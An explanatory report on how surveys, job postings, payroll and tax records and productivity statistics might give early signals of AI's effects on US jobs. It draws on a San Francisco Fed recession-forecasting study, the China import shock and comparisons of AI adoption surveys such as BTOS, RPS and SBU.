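# Surveys, job postings, payroll records and productivity statistics as early signals of AI's economic effects

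## What counts as soft data and administrative data, and how soon does each arrive?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists and governments have searched economic statistics for signs that artificial intelligence (AI) is changing employment, hiring, pay and productivity. They use surveys of firms and households, online job advertisements, payroll and tax records, and national productivity figures. Most of the research concerns the United States, where the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) and the Census Bureau produce most of the official numbers.

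Governments would like a leading indicator, a series that tends to move before the outcome they want to predict. But fast sources are rarely thorough: the Census Bureau publishes firms' answers about their AI use within three weeks of the period they cover, while its detailed counts of hires and departures take nine months to a year.

### Beliefs and outcomes, surveys and records

Economists commonly divide statistics into hard and soft data. *Do Vibes Predict Recessions?* (Petrosky-Nadeau, Sung and Wilson, 2026) defines hard data as realized quantities and prices, such as output, employment and interest rates. Soft data are beliefs, perceptions and narratives, such as consumers' expectations or the tone of news coverage.

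Administrative data are records that someone creates to run a tax, benefit or payroll system and that statisticians later reuse. Not all records are hard data, and a survey can produce hard data. For example, the official monthly count of US payroll jobs is hard data because it counts jobs that exist, but it comes from a survey. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Situation Technical Note*, the agency collects figures each month from the payroll records of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies.

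Administrative records can also contain soft data. The US WARN Act requires larger employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs and plant closures. If an employer writes on a notice that AI is the reason, that explanation is soft data because it is the employer's own account of its motives. Employers also have reason to slant that account. Brookings points out that a chief executive can take more pride in blaming AI for a layoff than in admitting to having hired too many people after the pandemic.

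Some sources are hard to classify as soft or hard data. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) asks whether a firm used AI in the past two weeks, which is a fact about what has already happened, but recorded only as yes or no. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) explains that the answers produce the percentage of businesses choosing each option. A shop whose owner drafts emails with a chatbot and a bank that has rebuilt its call centre around AI each count as one yes. The Substack essay *Soft Data vs. Hard Data* distinguishes the two types by numerical precision, which would make these answers soft data. Job postings are also hard to classify, because anyone can count the advertisements, but each one expresses a plan to hire.

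### Three kinds of survey question

The same essay more usefully distinguishes three kinds of question. Some concern a present fact, such as whether a firm employs more people than last month. Others concern an expectation, such as how many orders a firm will receive in six months. Others concern general mood ("How do you feel about the economy?"), and it is unclear what facts the answers should match. Headline confidence indexes often combine all three kinds into one number. For example, the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment index includes both households' views of their current finances and their outlook for business conditions five years ahead.

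Only survey answers about concrete present facts should track hard data closely. During the tariff scare of spring 2025, manufacturers' answers about general activity in the regional Federal Reserve surveys fell to perhaps their worst level since the pandemic, and their expectations looked worse still. Their answers about current shipments weakened much less, and their answers about employment barely weakened, in line with the official job figures.

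Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of firms in BTOS reported using AI and 20% to 23% expected to be using it within six months, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The higher range reflects firms' expectations, so quoting it as the adoption rate would overstate how many firms reported using AI.

Questions about cause are harder to classify. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026) discusses one that the Census Bureau has asked firms twice, about how AI affected their total employment over the previous six months. The answer is partly a judgement, even though the question is about the past, because a manager has to compare the firm's headcount with what it would have been without AI, which nobody observed.

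The answer to even a plain factual question depends on whether the respondent recognises the term used. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that, following an executive order, BTOS has used the term "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October 2026, with AI mentioned as the former name. The share of firms answering that they did not know whether they used the technology then rose, according to *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (International Business Times UK, 2026). That share could have risen without any change in the firms themselves.

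### The order in which effects might appear

If AI reduces a firm's need for workers, the firm is usually expected to start using AI first, then scale back its hiring plans, then post fewer jobs and hire fewer people. Employment in the affected occupations falls as the firm lays people off or doesn't replace those who leave. Unemployment rises if the people who would have held those jobs cannot find others. Output per hour, the standard measure of labour productivity, rises when firms produce as much in fewer hours, but the rise becomes visible nationally only once many firms have done so.

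Firms can skip steps or take them out of order. Managers may freeze hiring because of what they expect AI to do, before they use it. Firms fill some jobs through referrals or internal promotion without posting them, and they post others they don't intend to fill. Equitable Growth's *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* cites a 2024 analysis that put these "ghost jobs" at 18% to 22% of online listings.

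Attrition is probably the most important gap. Suppose 30 of a call centre's 100 staff quit each year, as is normal, but this year the firm replaces only 15 of them. It ends the year with 85 staff without having issued a layoff notice. People who quit generally cannot claim unemployment benefits, so the claims figures do not change either. The people who lose out are the 15 the firm would otherwise have hired, and no federal source can reliably identify when firms are shrinking in this way.

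Those 15 people may not show up as unemployed. BLS counts people as unemployed only if they had no work in the survey week, were available for work and had actively looked for it in the previous four weeks. Someone who stops looking is no longer counted in the labour force, and a graduate who wanted a programming job but took shifts in a café counts as employed.

Productivity can also rise before postings, hires or jobs change. If 100 workers produce 10% more in the same hours, output per hour rises by 10% with no change in the other three. This is plausible because Bonney and colleagues found that 66% of firms using AI for workers' tasks used it solely to augment them.

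### The main sources and their delays

The figures for the official series below come mainly from the agencies that run them. The Census Bureau sources are *Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) Data* (2022) and *National QWI (NQWI) Data*, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics sources are the technical note and *Quarterly Census of Employment and Wages*. The rows run roughly from fastest to slowest.

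| Source | What it counts | Sample | Frequency | Delay | Later revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online job postings | Advertisements on company sites and job boards | Whatever appears online | Daily | About a day | Providers may reclassify listings, often by private methods |
| Weekly benefit claims | People filing for or drawing unemployment insurance | All claims | Weekly | 5 days for new claims, 12 for continuing ones | Usually small, a week later |
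| Consumer surveys (University of Michigan) | Households' mood and expectations | Roughly 1,000 households | Monthly | Same month | Final figure replaces a mid-month one |
| BTOS | Share of firms using AI or expecting to; direction of change in jobs and sales | 1.2 million firms in six panels; about 10% respond | Every two weeks | About 18 days | Wording changes in November 2025 and October 2026 |
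| Executive panels | Managers' reports and forecasts for their own firms | Nearly 6,000 executives in the largest recent AI study | Varies | Weeks to months | Forecasts stand as given |
| Private payroll records (such as ADP) | Jobs and pay at the processor's clients, often by age and occupation | Millions of workers | Monthly | Days for headline figures, months for research | Mix of clients shifts over time |
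| Current Population Survey (CPS) | People in work, out of work and outside the labour force | About 60,000 households | Monthly | About 3 weeks | Yearly update of seasonal adjustment |
| Official payroll survey | Jobs, hours and earnings by industry | 119,000 employers with 622,000 worksites | Monthly | About 3 weeks | Two monthly revisions, then a yearly benchmark revision |
| Productivity | Output divided by hours worked | Compiled from other series | Quarterly | 5 to 6 weeks | About a month later, and again when output or hours change |
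| Quarterly tax-based job count (QCEW) | Jobs and wages on unemployment insurance records | 12.2 million employer reports | Quarterly | About 5 months | Quarterly, until the next year's first-quarter release |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI) | Jobs, hires and separations by industry, age and sex | State unemployment insurance records | Quarterly | Three quarters or more | Whole series, at each release |

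The executive study in the table, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), surveyed senior managers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia about the past three years and the next three.

In one round of the BTOS, firms answered between 5 and 18 October 2026 about the two weeks ending on 4 October, and the Census Bureau published the results on 22 October. Some surveys take much longer. In June 2025, the Census Bureau collected answers to a household survey that includes questions on AI, but it did not release them until April 2026, according to its *New Data Released From Household Trends and Outlook Pulse Survey* (2026).

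Hard data arrive in several versions, which statisticians call data vintages. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes its first estimate of a month's US payroll jobs early in the following month and revises it in each of the next two months as late replies come in. For March 2026, BLS (2026) scheduled the tax-based count for 28 August, together with a preliminary benchmark revision, its yearly correction of the payroll survey to near-complete tax records. The preliminary revision lowered the March total by 79,000 jobs, according to the American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026), and the final one is due in February 2027. A fair test of an early signal has to use the vintage that policymakers had at the time. The choice of vintage matters more now because payroll revisions have grown, as Decker (2026) found in *Measuring Payroll Employment*.

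Unlike the payroll survey, QWI reports hires and separations by workers' age. Its data typically arrive three quarters late, but the delay can be longer. When the Census Bureau announced the release for the third quarter of 2025, the latest national data were from the third quarter of 2024. Some measures, such as the count of hires that last into the next quarter, take longer still because they require that quarter's records.

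Sometimes the data never arrive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics collected no household survey data for October 2025 because of a lapse in federal funding, according to its *State Employment and Unemployment* (2026). This left a permanent gap in the data series used to calculate the unemployment rate.

### AI exposure scores

None of these sources directly measures AI's effect on a particular job. Researchers approximate it by giving each occupation an AI exposure score, which estimates how much of its work AI could do or is observed doing, and comparing jobs with high and low scores.

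The best-known scores come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. They started from O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks in more than 900 occupations. Human raters and the model GPT-4 then judged whether a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, could cut the time for each task by at least half with no loss of quality. A task is directly exposed if the model alone would be enough, and indirectly exposed if it would take extra software built on the model. One version of the score counts only directly exposed tasks. Another adds the indirect ones in full, and a middle version gives them half weight:

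exposure = share of tasks directly exposed + 0.5 × share indirectly exposed

An occupation with 20 equally weighted tasks, 4 of them directly exposed and 8 indirectly, scores 20% on the narrow version, 60% on the broad one and 40% on the middle one. The score describes what a model could speed up, so an occupation can rank high even if nobody in it uses AI.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has built a measure that Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) call observed exposure in *Labor Market Impacts of AI*. It combines the theoretical ratings with records of how people use Claude at work, and it gives more weight to tasks that users hand over entirely to the model than to those they do alongside it. This is closer to what employers might already be changing, but it covers only part of the market because many workers use other companies' models.

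An occupation can rank quite differently on potential exposure to AI and on current use of it. Brookings notes, for example, that several clerical and office jobs score high on exposure and low on use. The underlying task lists, which come from O*NET, are also weak. Equitable Growth reports that they draw on an average of only 71 observations per occupation, some of them from 2006.

A gap between exposed and unexposed jobs is also weak evidence that AI caused it, whichever exposure score researchers use, because the two groups differ in ways unrelated to AI. Employers in exposed occupations may have hired more heavily during the pandemic, and the work may be easier to do remotely, rely less on immigrant workers or suffer less from tariffs. One study that Brookings reviews found that postings in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. That timing fits rising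 interest rates better than AI.

The gap can also mislead about the size of the effect. If exposed jobs grow from 100 to 101 while other jobs grow from 100 to 106, exposed jobs have declined almost 5% relative to the others, even though they grew. The comparison overstates the damage to exposed occupations if displaced workers move into unexposed ones and raise employment there, and understates it if AI depresses hiring everywhere.

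Better evidence would track when individual firms adopted AI and what then happened to their payrolls. The Census Bureau has both the BTOS answers on AI use and the wage records behind QWI, but Equitable Growth found that the bureau has not linked them.

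## How well did soft and hard data warn of earlier shocks?

Nobody can yet judge how early these sources detect AI's effect on jobs, because economists still disagree about whether there has been one. Recessions offer a cleaner test because the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research body, identifies the month each US recession began and ended. Researchers can therefore check which statistics worsened beforehand. Since 1979, the NBER has taken about seven months on average to announce that a recession has begun, so a policymaker who wants to act early needs a forecast.

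### The San Francisco Fed's forecasting test

Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco built three versions of a forecasting model. One used only hard data (realized quantities and prices), one used only soft data (beliefs and narratives), and one used both. For each month from August 1999 to May 2026, they gave each version only the data vintage available to forecasters at the end of that month. August 1999 is the earliest month for which FRED-MD, a large database of US economic series, offers such vintages.

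The hard data consisted of more than 130 series in five groups: real activity (including jobs, output and unemployment claims), housing, the yield curve, other financial indicators, and inflation. The yield curve compares long-term with short-term interest rates. It inverts when short-term rates rise above long-term ones, which has often preceded a recession.

There were only nine soft series. Six came from the University of Michigan's consumer survey: the five answers that make up its sentiment index, and households' expectations about unemployment over the next year. The other three measured the tone of the Beige Book (the Federal Reserve's regular summary of business conditions in its districts), economic news in general, and newspaper coverage of policy uncertainty. Researchers built those three indexes years later, so a forecaster in 2001 could have read the articles but would not have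 had the scores.

The model first weights each series by how well it alone predicted past recessions. It then compresses each group into a few factors, which are common movements that together account for at least half of the group's variation. Finally, a logit regression turns the factors, including their values over the previous year, into a probability:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = weighted sum of the factors

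Here p is the probability that the economy will be in recession at any point in the next six months. The economists also ran the model for one, three and twelve months. With so many series and so few recessions, a model can easily fit coincidences, so they added a penalty that shrinks the weights and sets some of them to zero. They repeated the procedure every month, using only outcomes that had already occurred. They counted an alarm whenever p reached 25%, because they considered a one-in-four chance of a rare event a serious warning.

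### What one alarm was worth

By November 2025, 316 forecast months had a known six-month outcome. A recession month fell within the following six months for 43 of them, but not for the other 273. The first four columns of figures below come from the study, and the last two are calculated from its counts.

| Data and alarm threshold | Months correctly flagged (of 43) | False alarms (of 273) | Precision | Recall | Hit rate ÷ false-alarm rate | A 10% risk becomes |
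|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, 25% | 23 | 64 | 26% | 53% | 2.3 | 20% |
| Hard, 25% | 17 | 17 | 50% | 40% | 6.3 | 41% |
| Soft, 50% | 21 | 25 | 46% | 49% | 5.3 | 37% |
| Hard, 50% | 6 | 8 | 43% | 14% | 4.8 | 35% |

Precision is the share of alarms that were followed by a recession, and recall is the share of pre-recession months that had an alarm. At the 25% threshold, the soft-data model had higher recall than the hard-data model but lower precision. About a quarter of its alarms were correct, compared with half of the hard-data model's.

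The sixth column divides each model's hit rate (its recall) by its false-alarm rate, which shows how far an alarm should change a policymaker's mind. Precision does not show this directly because it also depends on how common recessions were in the sample. The soft-data model raised an alarm in 53% of pre-recession months and 23% of other months, so an alarm was 2.3 times as likely before a recession as at other times. The hard-data model raised an alarm in 40% of pre-recession months and 6% of others, a ratio of 6.3.

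If a policymaker puts the risk of recession at 10%, the odds are 1 to 9. A soft-data alarm multiplies those odds by 2.3, giving 2.3 to 9, or a 20% risk. A hard-data alarm multiplies them by 6.3, giving 6.3 to 9, or 41%. In both cases a recession remains less likely than not. Without an alarm, the risk falls only to 6% for soft data and 7% for hard data.

At the 50% threshold, soft data have higher precision as well as higher recall, reversing the ranking on precision at the lower threshold. Raising the threshold removed 39 of the soft-data model's false alarms and only two of its correct ones, while the hard-data model lost 11 of its 17 correct alarms. The soft-data model tends to produce higher probabilities, so part of its reputation for false alarms comes from the choice of threshold. The reversal holds for forecasts six and twelve months ahead, but at one and three months, hard-data alarms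 were more precise at both thresholds.

The published counts don't show how often the soft-data and hard-data alarms overlapped, so we can't calculate the recession risk when both sound together. Multiplying the two ratios is valid only if, once we know whether a recession is coming, one alarm doesn't change the chance of the other. This is doubtful because both models describe the same economy in the same month. At the 25% threshold, multiplying gives 2.3 × 6.3, or about 14.5, which would raise a 10% risk to 62%, but the true figure could be well above or below that. If every hard-data alarm had come with a soft-data alarm, the soft-data alarm would have added nothing and the risk would stay at 41%. If the two models had never given a false alarm in the same month, a double alarm would always have been right.

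The combined model avoids this problem by estimating the weights on both kinds of data together. The economists scored each version with F1, which balances precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Six months ahead, at the 25% threshold, the combined model scored 0.50, compared with 0.44 for hard data alone and 0.35 for soft data alone. At the 50% threshold it scored 0.56, compared with 0.21 for hard data and 0.47 for soft. Twelve months ahead, it scored lower than either kind of data alone at both thresholds.

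All these figures rest on only three recessions, those of 2001, 2008–09 and 2020. By the NBER's dates, 18 of the 43 months came before a recession began and the other 25 fell during one. Many of the "warnings" were therefore early recognition of a recession in progress, which is still useful when the official announcement takes seven months. The recession probability did not rise in either single-source model before the 2020 recession, since a pandemic does not build up in economic statistics.

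### Four episodes

These are the six-month probabilities at the moments when the models disagreed most.

| Month | Soft | Hard | Combined | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | 70% | 5% | 27% | No recession |
| September 2007 | 25% | 21% | 88% | Recession from January 2008 |
| December 2007 | 66% | 22% | 96% | Recession the next month |
| September 2011 | Over 60% | Much lower | 28% | No recession |
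| December 2011 | Over 60% | Much lower | 10% | No recession |
| July 2022 | 61% | Near zero | 13% | No recession |

The combined model could reach 88% in September 2007, when the other two gave 25% and 21%, because it adds up evidence from every group of data using its own weights rather than averaging the other two. Several moderate weaknesses can therefore produce a high total. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues split its forecasts into contributions from each group. In August 2007, housing raised the recession risk by about 15 percentage points, the yield curve by 11 and soft data by only 2. By June 2008, soft data alone raised it by about 86 points. In this episode, the clearest success in the sample, two kinds of hard data moved first and household sentiment weakened later.

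Soft data gave false alarms in 2003 and 2011, when the bad news did not affect most employers. In early 2003 the news was about the Iraq War. In late 2011 it was about Europe's sovereign debt crisis and the downgrade of US government debt after a standoff over the debt ceiling. The combined model reduced these alarms, but its recession probabilities of 27% in March 2003 and 28% in September 2011 were still above the 25% threshold. By December 2011, real activity, housing and the yield curve all pointed away from recession, and the combined probability had fallen to 10%.

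The 2001 recession shows the drawback of requiring hard data to confirm soft data. The soft-data recession probability rose beforehand and stayed high, but the recession was mild in most measures of activity and the hard-data probability stayed low throughout. As a result, the combined model's probability peaked at 38% in October 2001, a month before the recession ended.

### The vibecession of 2022

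In June 2022 the University of Michigan's sentiment index fell to an all-time low of 50, according to the university's *Inflationary concerns outweigh expected income growth* (2022). Daniel (2022), in *Consumers have never hated the U.S. economy this much*, called it "a huge recession warning sign". In July the index was 51.5, against 81.2 a year earlier, and households' expectations about unemployment were the worst since 2011. A week after those figures came out, Beach (2022), in *Commissioner's Statement on the Employment Situation News Release*, reported that employers had added 528,000 jobs in July and that unemployment had edged down to its pre-pandemic level of 3.5%. The word "vibecession", for an economy that feels like a recession without being one, comes from Kyla Scanlon's *The Vibecession* (2022).

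Some hard data misled people that summer too. The first estimates showed gross domestic product (GDP) shrinking for two quarters in a row, which many people treat as the definition of a recession. In September 2024 the government revised the second of those quarters from a fall of 0.6% to a rise of 0.3%, according to BEA's *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024). It was the only quarter from 2019 to 2023 whose direction changed. Axios' *About that 2022 "technical recession"* (2024) called the episode "a statistical illusion". In July 2022 GDP seemed to confirm households' gloom, but both were wrong, and the payroll figures were the better check.

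Two other well-known hard indicators also gave false alarms. The yield curve inverted in 2022, and the Sahm rule, a formula based on the unemployment rate, signaled a recession in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *US Recession Risk Is Receding as We Move Into 2026* (2025) notes that the economy avoided a recession both times. The yield curve is an input to the San Francisco model, whose combined recession probability reached 47% in April 2025, when sentiment was also weak. No recession followed. Requiring hard and soft data to agree reduces false alarms but does not eliminate them.

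People were gloomy mostly because of prices. According to the University of Michigan's *Consumers adjust to inflation as labor market expectations worsen* (2022), 49% of households blamed inflation for their falling living standards. Over half still expected their incomes to grow, and they did not appear worried about their own jobs. The index was a reasonable measure of how people felt about the cost of living, but forecasters mistook it for evidence about employment. Similarly, a survey could find growing anxiety about AI because of news coverage or dislike of the technology, even if no one had lost work.

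The link between sentiment and spending may also have weakened. Quartz reported that Austan Goolsbee, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, said the predictive power of sentiment had "degraded substantially over time" because many people now call the economy bad but keep spending. The San Francisco study cannot settle whether he is right, because it includes only three recessions, the last of which began in 2020.

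### Why soft data still helped once hard data were complete

Soft data could improve a forecast only because they arrive sooner. If so, they should add nothing once the agencies have published the hard data and finished revising them. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues tested this by rerunning their models with later vintages of the hard data, which included information no forecaster had at the time.

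Each version of the model received a score from 0 to 1 for how well it ranked pre-recession months above other months, whatever the alarm threshold. A random ranking would score about 0.14 for the six-month forecast. With the hard data available at the time, adding soft data raised the score by 0.158 one month ahead, 0.122 three months ahead and 0.081 six months ahead. With fully revised hard data, the gains were 0.030, 0.068 and 0.006.

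So most, but not all, of the benefit came from speed, and the economists conclude that soft data contain distinct information at horizons of up to six months. The results support this at one and three months. At six months the gain was only 0.006, and at twelve months adding soft data to revised hard data made the forecast considerably worse. One result also suggests that differences of this size are partly noise. Six months ahead, the combined model scored 0.559 with the original hard data but only 0.509 with the revised data, and better data should not normally make forecasts worse.

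The extra information in soft data seems to come from households. When the economists removed the Michigan survey, the combined model's six-month score fell to 0.461, below the 0.478 for hard data alone. Removing any one of the three text measures instead changed the score by at most 0.015. The study does not establish why the household survey helps. One plausible explanation is that people notice a cancelled shift or postpone buying a car before either appears in official statistics. That would be more encouraging for surveys that ask workers about their own jobs than for indexes built from news stories about AI.

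### A slower shock: Chinese imports after 2000

A recession affects most industries within a few months, and the NBER eventually dates it. AI might instead reduce hiring in a handful of occupations over many years while total employment keeps growing. There has been no earlier AI shock from which to estimate a hit rate or a false-alarm rate, so the ratios of 2.3 and 6.3 cannot be applied to AI.

The combined model's main strength is that it discounts gloomy beliefs when national statistics look healthy. This usually works for recessions, because a real one soon shows up in those statistics, but a slow, concentrated loss might not show up there for years. Officials who applied the same rule would then dismiss a correct warning, much as the combined model dismissed part of the warning in 2001.

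Chinese goods rose from 0.6% of US spending on goods in 1991 to 4.6% in 2007, with faster growth after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. According to *The China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2016), most economists around 2000 believed that trade had done little to reduce manufacturing employment, that workers who lost their jobs to imports could readily move to other regions, and that any harm would spread thinly across all low-skilled workers. There was evidence for this view. Manufacturing's share of US jobs had been falling since 1944, long before China exported much, so a further fall looked like a continuation of that trend.

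The view changed when researchers looked at places instead of the whole country. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), Autor, Dorn and Hanson divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties where people live and work. They calculated each zone's exposure to Chinese imports from its mix of industries, so a town that made furniture or toys counted as more exposed than one that made products China did not export. Imports can also rise because Americans want to buy more, so to isolate the effect of China's growing capacity, they used China's exports to eight other rich countries to predict US imports from China.

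"The China Syndrome" (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2013) compared a US commuting zone at the 75th percentile of exposure to Chinese imports with one at the 25th between 2000 and 2007. The more exposed zone lost an additional 4.5% of its manufacturing workers, and the share of its population in work fell by 0.8 percentage points more. From 1990 to 2007, Chinese competition explained about a quarter of the decline in US manufacturing employment.

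Autor, Dorn and Hanson reported these results in a 2012 working paper, and the journal article followed in October 2013. The working paper came out more than ten years after China joined the World Trade Organization and five years after the period it covered ended. By then the damage had lasted years, and the 2016 review found that wages and labour-force participation in exposed areas stayed depressed for at least a decade after the shock began.

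Slow data explain only part of the delay. The official payroll survey counted manufacturing jobs every month, and one clue was visible in the share of working-age people in manufacturing, which fell during the 2002–2007 expansion although it had risen during the expansions of the 1970s and 1980s. But the economists needed detailed local records to find out where jobs were lost and what happened to the people affected. They used the ten-yearly censuses of 1990 and 2000 and three pooled years of a large annual survey, 2006 to 2008.

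The delay also occurred because few economists were asking the question. Paul Krugman, a leading trade economist, later wrote that the 1990s consensus had looked at broad classes of workers and not at particular industries and communities. He called this "a major mistake" that he had shared, in a passage quoted in Noahpinion's *DeLong vs Krugman on globalization* (2018). The economist Brad DeLong disputes how both Krugman and Autor and colleagues assess the China shock, and considers rapid globalization one of the weaker causes of rising inequality (Equitable Growth, *Globalization*).

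Trade Adjustment Assistance, the government programme for workers who lose their jobs because of foreign trade, recorded little of the effect of Chinese imports. Autor and colleagues estimated that in the affected areas, spending per person on federal disability insurance rose by more than thirty times as many dollars as spending on Trade Adjustment Assistance. Much of the cost therefore fell on disability insurance, which nobody was watching as a measure of trade's effects.

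Economists who study AI have at least started with the narrower question, since exposure scores are meant to separate the occupations at risk from the rest. But AI use is harder to measure than Chinese imports were. Trade statistics recorded the value of those imports in enough detail for Autor and colleagues to assign them to 397 manufacturing industries. Nobody has comparable records of how much AI each industry uses, and the surveys that try to measure it give very different estimates.

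## Why do surveys disagree about how many firms and workers use AI?

Three US surveys from late 2025 put AI use at 18%, 41% and 78%. The 18% is the share of firms that use AI, the 41% is the share of workers who use it, and the 78% is the share of workers whose employer uses it, whether or not they do themselves. Allen (2026) compared the surveys for the Federal Reserve Board in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. The different units explain some of the gap, but more of it comes from who answered and how each survey defined AI.

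### Whom each survey asks

| Survey | Who answers | Responses | What counts as use | Estimate, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS) | Someone on behalf of the firm | About 20,000 per round | The firm used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 18% of firms |
| Real-Time Population Survey (RPS) | Adults aged 18 to 64, online | 5,000 to 6,000 | The worker uses generative AI for their job | 41% of workers |
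| Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU) | Executives | 1,032 | The firm uses at least one of seven technologies | 78% of workers are at such firms |

BTOS covers nonfarm businesses of any size with employees, and each firm in the sample receives it every 12 weeks for a year. One person answers for the whole firm, which is easier for a shop owner than for an office manager at a large company. In late 2025, 10% to 11% of respondents said they did not know whether their firm used AI.

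In the RPS, workers report their own AI use. Every quarter since August 2024, the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have used the survey to ask about generative AI, which creates text, images, audio or video on request. Their main question is "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" The question sets no minimum amount of use, so someone who occasionally tidies up an email with ChatGPT can answer yes.

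The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, which runs the SBU, asked executives about AI in November 2025. Its list of technologies included robotics, autonomous vehicles, machine learning for data processing, and text generation with large language models. A warehouse that used robots but no chatbots would therefore count as an AI user in the SBU, while none of its staff would count as AI users in the RPS.

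### Counting firms or counting workers

The 18% from BTOS is firm-weighted, so a firm with three employees counts as much as one with 30,000. The 78% from the SBU is employment-weighted, so each firm counts in proportion to its number of workers. The weighting matters because large firms use AI more and employ most workers. According to Allen, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of US firms but employ only 27% of workers.

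The table below applies the same BTOS answers to both distributions. The adoption rates, from Willison, are averages over the six surveys up to 4 October 2026. The rate for the smallest group is a simple average of the rates for four narrower size classes, which are all between 21% and 24%.

| Employees | Firms using AI | Share of all firms | Share of all workers | Points added, by firms | Points added, by workers |
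|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 22.6% | 95% | 26.6% | 21.4 | 6.0 |
| 50–99 | 27.9% | 2.6% | 7.6% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 33.5% | 1.5% | 9.7% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 40.7% | 0.9% | 56.2% | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| Total | | | | 23.0% | 34.2% |

The same answers give 23% if every firm counts equally and 34% if firms are weighted by their number of workers. Bonney and colleagues calculated both shares more accurately, from individual firms' replies, for November 2025 to January 2026, the period of the three surveys. They found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, and that those firms had 32% of the workers.

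The firm-weighted rate can be badly misleading for anyone watching for effects on jobs. If every firm with at least 250 employees that does not yet use AI adopted it, the firm-weighted rate would rise by half a percentage point, while the employment-weighted rate would rise by 33 points.

### What weighting leaves unexplained

Weighting by employment accounts for 14 points of the 60-point gap between the 18% and 78% estimates. The other 46 points separate two employment-weighted surveys of firms taken at about the same time, though Allen thinks different units and samples are probably the biggest cause of the disagreement.

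Firm size also does not seem to fully explain why reported AI use is higher in the SBU than in BTOS. In the SBU, 27% of respondents work at firms with 250 or more employees, compared with 2% in BTOS. If SBU executives had answered as BTOS firms of their size did in October 2026, about 30% would have reported using AI, but 69% did, almost a year earlier.

The SBU's longer list of technologies is part of the reason. In that survey, firms that use large language models to generate text employ 54% of workers, compared with 78% for firms that use any technology on the list. But 54% is still far above the 32% in the BTOS, even though the BTOS question covers every kind of AI.

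BTOS respondents may also define AI use more narrowly. The question is about what the business did in the past two weeks, and some managers probably don't count an employee's use of a chatbot. When the Census Bureau asked separately about workers' tasks, 23% of firms reported that workers used AI, while 18% reported using it in a business function, so some firms evidently answered yes about their workers and no about the business.

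In the BTOS, firms where workers use AI for their tasks employ 41% of workers, while in the RPS, 41% of workers use AI themselves. These figures would be consistent only if almost everyone at those firms used AI, but *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than half of workers in most occupations do. The RPS also includes government employees, whom the BTOS leaves out, but they could explain the discrepancy only if they used AI far more than other workers. More likely, some firms do not know that their staff use AI, or some workers overstate their use.

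Allen doubts that hidden use by employees is still a major cause, because the executives in the SBU report such high rates. That inference is reasonable for the SBU, but it does not show that whoever fills in the BTOS form is equally well informed. Respondents who admit they don't know cannot account for the difference, because even if all of them worked at firms that used AI, the BTOS rate would rise only to about 29%. Executives may also feel pressure to report AI use because it makes a firm look efficient, but nobody has measured how much this raises the reported rates.

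Surveys of workers agree with each other much better. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming) found that 45% of workers used generative AI for work in the second quarter of 2026. That summer, *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) found the same share using AI for work at least monthly. Gallup got 50% in February by counting any use over a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* (2026).

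BTOS and the RPS also agree on which industries use AI most. In both, the information industry comes first (37% of firms, 70% of workers), followed by finance and professional services, then real estate, then wholesale trade. Accommodation and food services come last (8% of firms, 21% of workers). A policymaker can therefore trust these surveys more on how industries rank than on how many firms or workers use AI.

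Payment records don't depend on how people interpret a question, but they have a sampling problem. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reported that more than half of "all businesses" paid for an AI product or service in September 2026. The data come from Ramp, which provides company cards and payment software, and the figure of 55.9% covers businesses in Ramp's own transaction data (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*). In the same month, BTOS found that about 24% of firms used AI. The blog is wrong to describe Ramp's figure as the share of "all businesses", because Ramp's customers are not a random sample of American firms.

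### The false jump of November 2025

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could correctly answer no. With this wording, the adoption rate rose from 4.6% at the start of 2024 to 10% in September 2025, according to EIG, a US think tank. On 17 November the Bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the rate was 17.3%.

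That is a rise of about 7 points in two months, after a rise of 3.9 points in the whole year to September. Most of the rise came from the new question wording, so joining the two series would make adoption look about ten times as fast as before. The size of the break also varies by industry, which distorts comparisons between industries. Allen reports that the new wording added 7.5 points in manufacturing, an increase of 159%, and 10.6 points in professional services, an increase of 47%. As a result, professional firms went from being almost five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI to less than three times as likely.

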